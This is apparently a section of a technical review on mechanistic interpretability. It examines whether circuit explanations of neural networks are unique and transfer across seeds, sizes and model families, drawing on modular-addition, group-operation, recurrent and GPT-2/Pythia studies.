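One reply to these results is that the tests were too lenient. In the two-unit XOR network, an interchange intervention can combine $h_1$ from a run where both inputs are 0 with $h_2$ from a run where both are 1. This gives $y = 0 - 2 = -2$, so the network outputs 0. "OR but not AND" predicts this output, while "exactly one of OR and AND" predicts 1. This single intervention therefore rules out the second interpretation, even though it fits all the ordinary inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the general point that adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that answer every question exactly.

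A strict criterion can also identify a single explanation in a language model. When He and colleagues tested every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on indirect object identification (IOI), each of the five retrained copies had exactly one sufficient pair. OpenAI's original model had no sufficient pair, so an unstable search cannot explain why it needed three heads.

Whether an explanation is unique may also depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) exhaustively tested subsets of selected neuron groups in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high, perhaps because many interventions can change a close decision.

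Stricter tests don't always leave one explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with few connections in common can each closely reproduce a model's behavior. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with model size that some produce nearly the same output by coincidence. Preferring simpler explanations may not leave only one either. Méloux and colleagues found that it didn't in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an otherwise valid circuit.

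Another reply is that the explanations agree at a coarser level. All the valid interpretations of the two-unit XOR network are compatible with its hidden units recording how many inputs are 1. In the copying experiments, the connections common to all conditions included most of the previous-token and induction heads known to do the copying. But a coarser description does not always help. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size only by whether they were mainly in early, middle or late layers, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for random sets of connections.

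Méloux and colleagues also question whether explanations need to be unique, since several may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. But before testing whether an interpretation transfers, researchers should find out which parts of it hold in every valid explanation of the original network. If half of those explanations place a step in an early layer and half place it in a late one, finding the step in a late layer of a second network does not count against transfer.

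## Small networks whose algorithms can be read

Some tasks are small enough for researchers to test a network on every possible input. In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $n-1$ and must output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $n$. With $n = 59$, there are only 3,481 pairs. Two networks that get every pair right give the same answers, so differences between their algorithms cannot come from different mistakes, unlike in language models, where they might. The networks can still give different scores to the wrong answers.

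Researchers train a network on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. As *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) explains for a related task, the test pairs are new combinations of familiar elements, so a network that has only memorized its training pairs will fail.

### Adding angles

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. The network added numbers in three steps, treating them like the hours on a clock.

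First, it places each number on a circle by storing the cosine and sine of the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/n$ and the whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. Second, it combines the two angles by multiplication:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb$$

Third, it gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the modular sum.

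Take $10 + 3$ on an ordinary clock, with $n = 12$ and $k = 1$. The number 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). The formulas give (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30°, or one o'clock. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbors 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7 scores −1.

The correct answer leads by only 0.13, and with 59 numbers the lead would be about 0.006. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles:

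$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{n}(a+b-c)\right)$$

On a circle with $k = 5$, neighboring numbers are 150° apart, so 0 and 2, the neighbors of 1, each score −0.87. When the scores from the two circles are added, the answer 1 has a total of 2 and no other answer has a total above 1.

Chughtai and colleagues summarize the evidence for this account: the network's embeddings (the vectors it assigns to its inputs) contained the sines and cosines of the first step, its neurons contained the sines and cosines of the sum, and its logits had the predicted form. The main analysis covered a single network, but later work has repeatedly found circular embeddings. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found them.

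### The clock and the pizza

The second step needs multiplication, which attention can provide. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed a transformer's attention so that it always gave both inputs equal weight. The network still learned to add, but with a different algorithm. They called Nanda's algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza.

A pizza network averages the two embeddings. The midpoint of two points on a circle lies inside the circle:

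$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

All pairs with the same modular sum have midpoints on one line through the center. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15°, and the midpoint of 6 and 7, whose sum is also 1, lies on the same line across the center. The network can identify the line by taking absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. The resulting score is approximately

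$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The first factor depends on how far apart the inputs are, and the second is the clock's score. For $10+3$, the first factor shrinks every score to 26% of the clock's value. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center of the circle and every answer scores zero. For such pairs, the network must use circles with other frequencies.

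Zhong and colleagues tested the clock and pizza accounts on two networks trained to add modulo 59, one with fixed attention and one with normal attention. In the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits of single circles, and the clock formula explained about 75%. When they removed all but one circle, this network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed on pairs of inputs at particular distances from each other, as the pizza formula predicts. The normal-attention network's failures did not depend on distance. With three circles left, the fixed-attention network was 91.4% accurate and the normal-attention network was still 100% accurate.

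They then trained transformers with one to four layers, varying the random starting weights, the width of the one-layer networks and the "attention rate", which ranges from fixed attention (0) to normal attention (1). They classified the networks by whether the score of the correct answer depended on the distance between the inputs, and by whether changes to either input's embedding affected the scores in the same way. Most networks became clocks at high attention rates and pizzas at low ones, and wider networks needed a higher rate to become clocks. Some networks appeared to combine the two algorithms.

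Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and fewer than 12% of the deeper ones did. Others formed lines or looping curves. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later traced these shapes to the way the embeddings were plotted. Plotting two waves of the same frequency against each other gives a circle, but plotting waves of different frequencies gives a curve that can be mistaken for evidence of a new algorithm. This explains the other shapes but probably not the low percentages, because the test for circularity checked each wave separately. The test was also strict, requiring a score of 99.5% to pass.

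### Composing permutations

Modular addition is a group operation. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every combination can be undone. Another group, $S_5$, consists of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and its rule is to perform one rearrangement after the other.

Chughtai and colleagues extended the trigonometric algorithm to all finite groups using representations, which assign a matrix $\rho(g)$ to each element $g$ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. In their account, the network converts its inputs $a$ and $b$ to matrices, multiplies them, and scores each answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})$. The trace is largest when $c$ is the correct product. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, twice the clock's score.

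"A Toy Model of Universality" examines networks trained on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds each, and 50 more networks trained on $S_5$. In one $S_5$ network studied in detail, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and removing the rest did not change the loss. Removing the matrix product for the more important representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Every network appeared to use circuits that multiply matrix representations of the group's elements, but the seed affected which representations a network learned and how many. Most of the 50 networks used two, and some used more.

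In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup with 128 networks for $S_5$ and 100 for $S_6$, the permutations of six objects. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, where the matrices are the numbers 1 and −1. They argued that the networks instead sort permutations into cosets, such as the set of all permutations that move the object in position 1 to position 5.

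Two permutations together move an object from position 1 to position 5 if the first moves it from position 1 to some position $m$ and the second moves it from $m$ to position 5. A neuron can check this by assigning the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions. It takes the number for the position where the first permutation puts the object and subtracts the number for the position from which the second permutation moves an object to position 5. The result is zero exactly when the two positions match. Checking all 25 combinations of starting and final position identifies the product of the two permutations.

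If this account is right, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should lower the loss, because ReLU discards negative values and each neuron therefore does not respond to some of the mismatches. In the $S_5$ networks, the replacement reduced the average loss from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$, although the networks had been trained with ReLU.

Two teams had thus described different algorithms for the same kind of network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained another 100 networks on $S_5$ and concluded that both teams were right about individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. The matrices of a representation can permute a small set of vectors. The networks tend to have at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors in such a set, and these neurons have the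 properties both earlier teams reported.

The new account also explains some of the differences between seeds. $S_5$ has two main four-dimensional representations. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for one and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Networks learn the representation that needs fewer neurons much more often, though the choice in any one run is still unpredictable.

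Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. A program builds an idealized network from the explanation and calculates how much the real network can differ from it. If the explanation is good, the program can guarantee high accuracy in less time than it takes to try every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks but gave a guarantee of zero for about half. The program they built from the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network. A low guarantee does not refute an explanation, because it may be well below the network's actual accuracy. But Wu and colleagues also inspected the networks and found that 45% departed from their explanation in identifiable ways, for example by lacking neurons for some of the pairs.

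These 100 networks were trained the same way and had essentially perfect accuracy, but a detailed interpretation that was correct for one would have been wrong for many of the others. Some of the exceptions had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results were in the same direction as before. The interventions therefore support the account less strongly than they had seemed to.

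### One algorithm or a looser description?

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention all use one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the exact theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10.

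A prime such as 59 cannot be split up this way, but waves can still narrow down the answer. Suppose $n = 7$ and the correct answer is 0. A cosine wave of frequency 1, centered on the answer, is positive only at 6, 0 and 1, and one of frequency 3 is positive only at 5, 0 and 2. Only 0 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets.

They trained networks with one to four layers, using ten seeds for each combination of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). When they replaced the neurons with fitted waves, all ten networks kept their perfect accuracy under most settings. For the deeper layers of transformers, they had to use a more flexible formula. In separate experiments, they trained 500 networks of each architecture at several widths.

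This is good evidence that the neurons compute waves, but it adds little support for the remainder theorem because, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge, any neuron that computes a wave is active on an approximate coset as they define it. The clock and pizza algorithms already consisted of waves, so they fit the new description automatically.

The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of $n$, and this matched the networks well for $n$ up to several thousand. The prediction could have failed, since single-layer networks without trainable embeddings, which it does not cover, learn about $n/2$ frequencies. However, the derivation assumes only that the network adds up waves of random frequencies, and it shows that a logarithmic number is enough for the correct answer to stand out. A clock with several circles also meets that assumption, so the prediction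 applies to it too.

More specific support comes from 5,000 networks trained with $n = 66$, which disproportionately learned frequencies that produce exact cosets. The original trigonometric account does not predict this. But the networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that do not fit the exact theorem.

*On the geometry and topology of representations*, from many of the same researchers, examines the signals that reach the first layer of neurons. The main text reports 703 networks across four architectures, but the appendix reports 703 of each. In both clock and pizza networks, including the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, the signals for one frequency formed a disc, as averaging the embeddings would predict. The clock account predicts a circle at this point, so this result corrects that account.

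The fourth architecture fits the unified account only under a looser description. That network receives the two embeddings side by side, and its signals form a torus, the surface of a ring, in four dimensions. The paper counts this as the same mechanism because a torus can be projected onto a disc. But the projection loses information because it sends all pairs of opposite inputs, which are separate on the torus, to the center of the disc. Clock and pizza networks also remained statistically distinguishable. The appendix labels the differences anywhere from "subtle" to "extremely strong", depending on the measure.

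The 2025 work combines a discovery about clocks and pizzas with a description broad enough to cover both. To test whether that description captures a common mechanism, researchers could remove all but one frequency from many networks of each architecture and predict which pairs the networks will get wrong. If one formula, fixed in advance, predicted the errors from the frequency alone, the case for a common algorithm would be strong. If the errors also depended on the distance between the inputs, but only in some architectures, the description would omit part of the mechanism. The single-circle test by Zhong and colleagues suggests the second outcome, but it compared only two networks.

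McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets, but they have not tested groups between the cyclic groups of modular addition and the permutation groups. A fair test on a new group would require defining its approximate cosets before looking at the networks.

### Recurrent networks

Neuroscientists often train recurrent networks on simplified versions of laboratory tasks. These networks process a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. Researchers can describe the computation by the state's dynamics, or how it changes over time, and particularly by its fixed points, the states at which it stops changing.

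Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and Individuality in Neural Dynamics across Large Populations of Recurrent Networks*, trained thousands of networks with several common architectures. In one task, the network had to remember the latest value, positive or negative, on each of three input channels. A natural solution has eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of values, and inputs move the state from one to another. The arrangement of fixed points and the transitions between them were often the same across architectures, but the geometry of the activations varied considerably, so comparing geometry alone would have overstated how much the networks' dynamics differed.

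In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, including memory and navigation, to study what makes solutions more or less varied. They compared the networks' weights, dynamics and behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Harder tasks made the dynamics more alike but the weights more different, perhaps because fewer dynamics can solve a harder task but many sets of weights can still produce them. Larger networks and regularization that favored simpler connections reduced the variation in weights, dynamics and behavior.

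An interpretation of the dynamics may therefore transfer between networks trained on a hard task even when an interpretation of the weights does not. The effect of size is encouraging for research on large models, but these networks were much smaller and each learned a single task.

### From toy tasks to language models

The toy $S_5$ networks refute the general claim that a detailed interpretation transfers whenever two networks share a training recipe and give the same answers on every input. They cannot establish how often transfer fails in language models, which learn many tasks at once and may reuse the same components for several of them. The disputes over these small networks also suggest that researchers will find it hard to agree on the algorithm of a much larger one.

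An algorithm found in a toy network may also be the wrong one to look for in a larger model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama, Meta's family of language models, calculates times of day with ordinary base-10 addition rather than a clock with a period of 12 or 24 hours. When the model worked out what time is four hours after 18:00, neurons with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 pushed its activations toward the correct answer, while those with periods of 50 and 100 were almost inactive. Llama represents numbers as waves, as the toy networks do, but it doesn't match the periods of those waves to the length of the cycle.

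## Language models that differ only in their random seed

Language models that differ only in their random seed are the easiest case for transfer. If an interpretation of one fails on another, the reason cannot be a difference in architecture, data or settings.

Training several copies of a model is expensive, so many comparisons use two public collections. The first is from Mistral, a 2021 Stanford project (unrelated to the French company) that retrained GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium five times each. The GPT-2 small runs used the seeds 21, 49, 81, 343 and 777, and each lasted 400,000 steps on OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's training text. The second is PolyPythias, the set of Pythia runs that van der Wal and colleagues compared. It also provides checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training.

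### Neurons that respond to the same inputs

In an early study of the Mistral models, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for individual neurons that recur in every training run. They ran five models on 100 million tokens of text and calculated how strongly each neuron's activations in one model correlated with those of every neuron in the other four.

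Some correlation would appear even if no neuron had a real counterpart, because all the models respond to many of the same properties of the text. To measure this background level, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of them and repeated the search. They then calculated each neuron's excess correlation:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\right)$$

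Here $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation with the $j$th random mixture. A neuron whose best matches average 0.7 with neurons and 0.3 with mixtures has an excess correlation of 0.4. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, although they saw no principled reason for any particular cutoff.

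By this standard, just over 1% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) were universal, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. One explanation Gurnee and colleagues offer is that larger models have a smaller share of universal neurons, but Pythia-160M is about as large as GPT-2 small, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

The models may have learned the same features despite these low shares, because two models can divide the same features among their neurons in different ways. For example, a neuron in one model might respond to commas, years, Canadian places and negation, while a neuron in another responds to commas and three other features. If the features are independent and contribute equally, the two neurons correlate at only 0.25, even though both models detect commas equally well. Similarly, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Kurochkin, 2026)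 found that when SAE features fail to reappear with another SAE seed, the subspaces they occupy still do.

The correlation test therefore works best for neurons that respond to one feature, and most of the universal neurons seem to be of this kind. They are inactive on most tokens, strongly active on a few, and usually easy to interpret. Some respond to a single word. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it.

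A high correlation between two neurons can also overstate how similar they are. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates among the universal neurons of a single model, including 105 that respond to the start of the text. One possibility they consider is that such neurons share one feature but also respond to different rare features, which would barely affect a correlation over ordinary text. Matched neurons in different models could differ in the same way.

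The models were more alike in where certain kinds of neuron occur than in their individual neurons, which usually have no counterpart in another run. In all five GPT-2 medium runs, neurons that raise the scores of a related group of tokens, such as years, become more common after the middle of the network, and neurons that lower such scores become much more common at the very end.

### Attention heads with matching patterns

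Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention heads across many more runs. They trained 26 configurations of small language models. They trained 24 of these 50 times each, using models with 2, 4 or 8 layers that varied in the number of heads per layer, the optimizer and whether they had MLPs. They trained the other two, which had GPT-2 small's 12-layer architecture, five times each.

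An attention pattern is a table of how much weight each token gives to itself and to every earlier token. Its rows and columns refer to tokens, so researchers can compare the patterns of two heads directly, without first aligning the networks' coordinates. Bali and colleagues took each head in one run and calculated the cosine similarity between its pattern and that of every head in the same layer of another run, averaged over 100 prompts. They kept the best match, repeated this for all the other runs, and averaged the results:

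$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_{g}\ \bar s_n(h, g)$$

$N$ is the number of runs, and $\bar s_n(h,g)$ is the average similarity between head $h$ and head $g$ in run $n$. A stability of 1 means that every other run has a head with the same pattern in that layer.

In one 8-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5, and it rose again in the last layers. The other 8-layer and 12-layer models also tended to be least stable near the middle. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models, but the 12-layer models also had different training data, so their results do not isolate the effect of depth. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, the scores rose only slightly. Most heads still matched a head in the same layer, although middle-layer heads matched one in a neighboring layer more often than other heads did.

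AdamW is a version of the common optimizer Adam that also shrinks the weights a little at each step. Using it instead of Adam also made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, while prediction quality hardly changed. A setting with almost no effect on performance can therefore change how much the runs agree, so a claim about "all runs of GPT-2 small's architecture" is too vague.

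Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. It is plausible but uncertain that the larger weights cause the instability. In the 8-layer models, the correlation between query weight size and stability ranged from −0.84 to −0.03. The correlations in the 2-layer models are uninformative, because a correlation calculated from two points is always 1 or −1.

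### What attention patterns leave out

A matching attention pattern does not establish a matching causal role, so two heads could have a stability of 1 and still contribute to different behaviors. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), which looks for the IOI circuit's head types in other language models, makes this distinction in its title.

Idle attention heads can also make two runs look more alike. Heads in language models often put all their attention on the first token. Gurnee and colleagues found that the vector the median head in GPT-2 medium would write from that token is 19.4 times smaller than the average vector it would write from other tokens. Attending to the first token therefore effectively switches the head off. Two heads that are off most of the time will have very similar attention patterns, even if they do different things when they are on.

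Short prompts also raise the scores. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all the available tokens does something very different from one that attends only to the previous token. But the first token in a prompt can attend only to itself, and the next few have few tokens to attend to, so the cosine similarity of the two heads' patterns is higher on a five-token prompt (0.68) than on a 50-token prompt (0.30). Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and this effect could account for part of the fall.

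The dip in the middle layers may also arise because heads there are less alike. Within a single run, heads in the same layer were most similar in early and late layers and least similar in the middle. A head from a layer of similar heads has many chances of a good match in another run, while a distinctive head may have only one. Researchers could correct for this by subtracting the score of each head's best match within its own run, much as Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the score for random mixtures.

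The dip would not matter much if the unstable heads had little effect on the model's predictions. Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time and measured how much the predictions worsened. Unstable heads were relatively more important in later layers, but the correlations were small and noisy.

They also concluded that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. This could well be true, since different sets of heads can write similar information. However, they scored the heads by the cosine similarity of their attention patterns and the stream by CKA, which can be high even between untrained models, so the two scores can't be compared. A fair test would apply the same measure to the heads' outputs and the stream, with an untrained baseline for each.

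### Counting the units that carry an answer

He and colleagues used interventions to find which components carry the information needed for a task. They started with 30 small recurrent networks that differed only in their seeds. Each network had six hidden units. It read six bits and, after each one, output whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 were correct on all 64 possible sequences.

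To find the units that store this running result, He and colleagues used interchange interventions. For example, a network reads 110, which has an even number of 1s, and in a separate run reads 100, which has an odd number. The researchers copy the activations of some hidden units from the second run into the first, then let the network continue with 010. If those units carry the running result, the network behaves as if the first three bits had been 100 and answers "even" for the whole sequence instead of "odd".

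They tested every set of hidden units on all 512 combinations of this kind. If $\mu_S$ is the share of cases in which swapping the set $S$ produces the predicted answer, the circuit size at a threshold $\tau$ is

$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\}$$

At a threshold of 0.9, the smallest sufficient number of units was two in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

The networks make no mistakes, so different mistakes cannot explain this result. The order of the units cannot explain it either, because reordering them does not change a count. The networks may still share an algorithm. All 30 could store one value and flip it at every 1, but spread that value over different numbers of units.

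### Indirect-object identification in six GPT-2 models

The same method produced the head counts for OpenAI's GPT-2 small and the five Mistral copies. The table gives the scores behind those counts. Each score is the share of 2,048 pairs of IOI prompts on which the best set of heads of a given size switched the answer. The sets of three or more heads come from the 14 candidate heads in each model.

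| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed at 0.9 | Heads needed at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |

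The counts are sensitive to the threshold. With seed 343, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.91 would change the count from two heads to three. Two models can also have the same count but quite different scores, as seeds 343 and 81 do at 0.90.

The scores also change during training. Seed 21 is the copy whose count at 0.95 rose and fell again over the second half of its run. At five checkpoints in that period, its best pair scored 0.958, 0.937, 0.944, 0.940 and 0.963. This 0.026 range is a rough baseline for judging differences between seeds. The final scores for seeds 21 and 777 differ by only 0.007. The scores for seeds 49 and 343 are lower than all five checkpoint scores, so those two models probably differ from seed 21 in how much their best pair carries.

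The gap between OpenAI's model and the copies is much larger. The best pair of heads in OpenAI's model scores 0.466, while the best pair in each copy scores at least 0.905. The choice of threshold does not explain the difference, because at any threshold from 0.48 to 0.90, OpenAI's model needs three heads and every copy needs two.

The seed may not explain the gap either, because the recipes differ in more than the training text. The Mistral models divide the attention scores in each layer by the layer's number, counting from 1, and OpenAI's model does not. With only one run of OpenAI's recipe, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the recipe and how much from chance. Only the differences among the five copies are clearly due to the seed, and these are moderate.

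The positions of the heads also separate OpenAI's model from the five copies. The three heads in OpenAI's model are in layers 7 and 8, and all are S-Inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name. In each copy, one head of the pair is in layer 8 and the other is in layer 9 or 10. The copies may therefore share an arrangement that OpenAI's model lacks. To find out, researchers would have to identify what each head in a pair does, for example by testing whether the later one copies names.

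### How much evidence a claim about a circuit needs

The table is exact for its 2,048 prompt pairs, but researchers usually test a circuit on a smaller sample and report that it works if its score exceeds the threshold. If they try hundreds of sets of heads, the best score is probably partly luck. He and colleagues simulated this procedure for the six GPT-2 models, using claims that were false by half a percentage point. The procedure accepted these false claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

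As an alternative, they propose certificates, which are rules for deciding when the evidence for a claim is strong enough. The researcher performs one intervention at a time on random prompts and keeps a running score of how much better the results fit a success rate above the threshold than any rate at or below it. The researcher asserts the claim once the score reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 if the acceptable error rate $\alpha$ is 5%. If the claim is false, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the researcher can check the score after every intervention and stop once it reaches 20.

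The number of interventions depends on $D^*$, the average evidence that one intervention provides against the closest possible network for which the claim is false. The logarithm of the score grows by roughly $D^*$ per intervention at best, and it has to reach $\log(1/\alpha)$. A certificate that is sure to assert a true claim therefore needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

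interventions. For the claim that a set of heads succeeds more often than $\tau$, when its true success rate is $\mu$,

$$D^* = \mu\log\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}$$

To confirm that some pair of heads scores above 0.9, the formula gives a minimum of about 69 interventions for seed 81, where the best pair scores 0.975, and about 19,000 for seed 343, where the best pair scores 0.905. The certificates that He and colleagues ran needed a median of 391 interventions for seed 81 and 72,728 for seed 343. The two models have the same circuit size, but confirming it took almost 200 times as many interventions for seed 343. Near the threshold, halving the gap between the best score and 0.9 roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed.

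When $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data is enough, as with the two specially built networks whose outputs are identical at a chosen delay. Those outputs provide no evidence about which network one has, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

Showing that a circuit is small is easier than showing that no smaller one exists, because the first requires finding only one pair that is enough, while the second requires evidence against every pair. He et al. search for such a pair by averaging the scores of all the candidates. With 106 candidates, a single good one can raise the average to 20 if its score reaches 2,120. Because the scores of good candidates grow exponentially, this takes only about two and a half times as long as reaching 20.

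### Certified circuits in larger models

He and colleagues then tested certificates on seven instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow instructions) with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, naming a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each test, they recorded the claim, the candidate sets of heads and the expected number of interventions. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, and in 89% of these cases the number of interventions fell within the predicted range. The certificates protect against sampling error, but they do not establish that the number of heads is a good way to compare mechanisms, or that the same heads matter for prompts unlike those in the test.

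For six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the certificates established the exact circuit size at a threshold of 0.9. The clearest comparison is on the capitals task in Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needs exactly two heads, while the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models need exactly three. All three are at least 99.9% accurate. The 1.5-billion model also needs one head fewer than the other two at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95, so the difference is not due to scores falling just on either side of one cutoff.

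A difference in head count between model sizes could still come from the training runs rather than from size, because there is only one model of each size and the count can differ by one head between GPT-2 copies trained with different seeds. On IOI, the certified ranges for the four Qwen2.5 models, from smallest to largest, were 3–4, 3–5, 3–6 and 2–7 heads. These ranges overlap, so they do not establish whether larger models use more heads for this task.

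### Timing, position and size

Runs with different seeds acquire an ability at nearly the same point in training. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed ten runs of Pythia-410M as they learned to match verbs to subjects, as in "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are". A model was counted as correct only if it preferred the right verb in both sentences of such a pair. At step 512, every run was below 2% accuracy. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, all ten were between 88.5% and 100%. Trott found that the heads that attend to the previous token also appear at similar times across Pythia seeds.

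The models' large-scale organization can also be similar. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps tokens according to how strongly they affect each attention head. The maps for four seeds have the same overall shape and share several smaller structures. However, the researchers studied only one of the four models in detail and could not explain the differences between them.

Exact positions are less consistent. The layer of the previous-token heads varies between seeds, and *Position* reports that the layers of the heads most responsible for resolving ambiguous words vary too. Most individual neurons have no close counterpart in a network trained from another seed, and the number of heads or units that carry an answer can change between runs. To transfer across seeds, an interpretation will therefore usually have to describe what a component does and roughly how deep it is, without specifying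 its index or the number of similar components.

Even these descriptions may depend on when researchers examine each run. Yao and colleagues measured circuit size as the smallest number of neurons at the subject's position that accounted for at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. This number usually kept falling until about halfway through training, long after the models had learned the task. Most of the important neurons stayed the same within a run, but the attention heads that passed on their information often changed. In the larger Pythia-1B, two heads controlled the behavior early in training and a third took over later. If two runs go through such a change at different times, comparing them at a single checkpoint could make a difference in timing look like a difference in mechanism. Comparing several checkpoints from each run, which PolyPythias provides, would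 distinguish these two possibilities.

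## Language models of different sizes and families

A retrained copy of GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, like the original, so researchers can look for a counterpart to each head. Pythia-160M also has 144 heads, but Pythia-6.9B has 1,024, so most heads in the larger model cannot have a separate counterpart in the smaller one. Circuit sizes are also hard to compare, because three heads are 2% of the smaller model's heads but 0.3% of the larger one's.

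Models from different families differ in still more ways. Pythia and Qwen2.5 have different training data, training settings, attention mechanisms and tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). Any of these could explain a difference between their circuits. The random seed could also explain it, and is hard to rule out because developers usually release only one run of each model.

### Induction heads

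Induction heads are the best evidence that a mechanism can recur in very different models. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" and raises that token's score as the next token. It finds that token because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has marked it as coming after "Mrs".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. They counted an attention head as an induction head if, on repeated sequences of random tokens, it attended to the token that had followed the current token earlier and made the model more likely to predict it. These heads formed in every model size with at least two layers, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. During the same period, the models became much better at in-context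 learning, which is the use of earlier text to predict later text.

An ordinary one-layer model cannot form induction heads, because an induction head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could also use the previous token, one-layer models acquired in-context learning. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of this ability. But they had no ablations for their largest models, so the evidence for those models was mainly that the heads and the ability appeared together.

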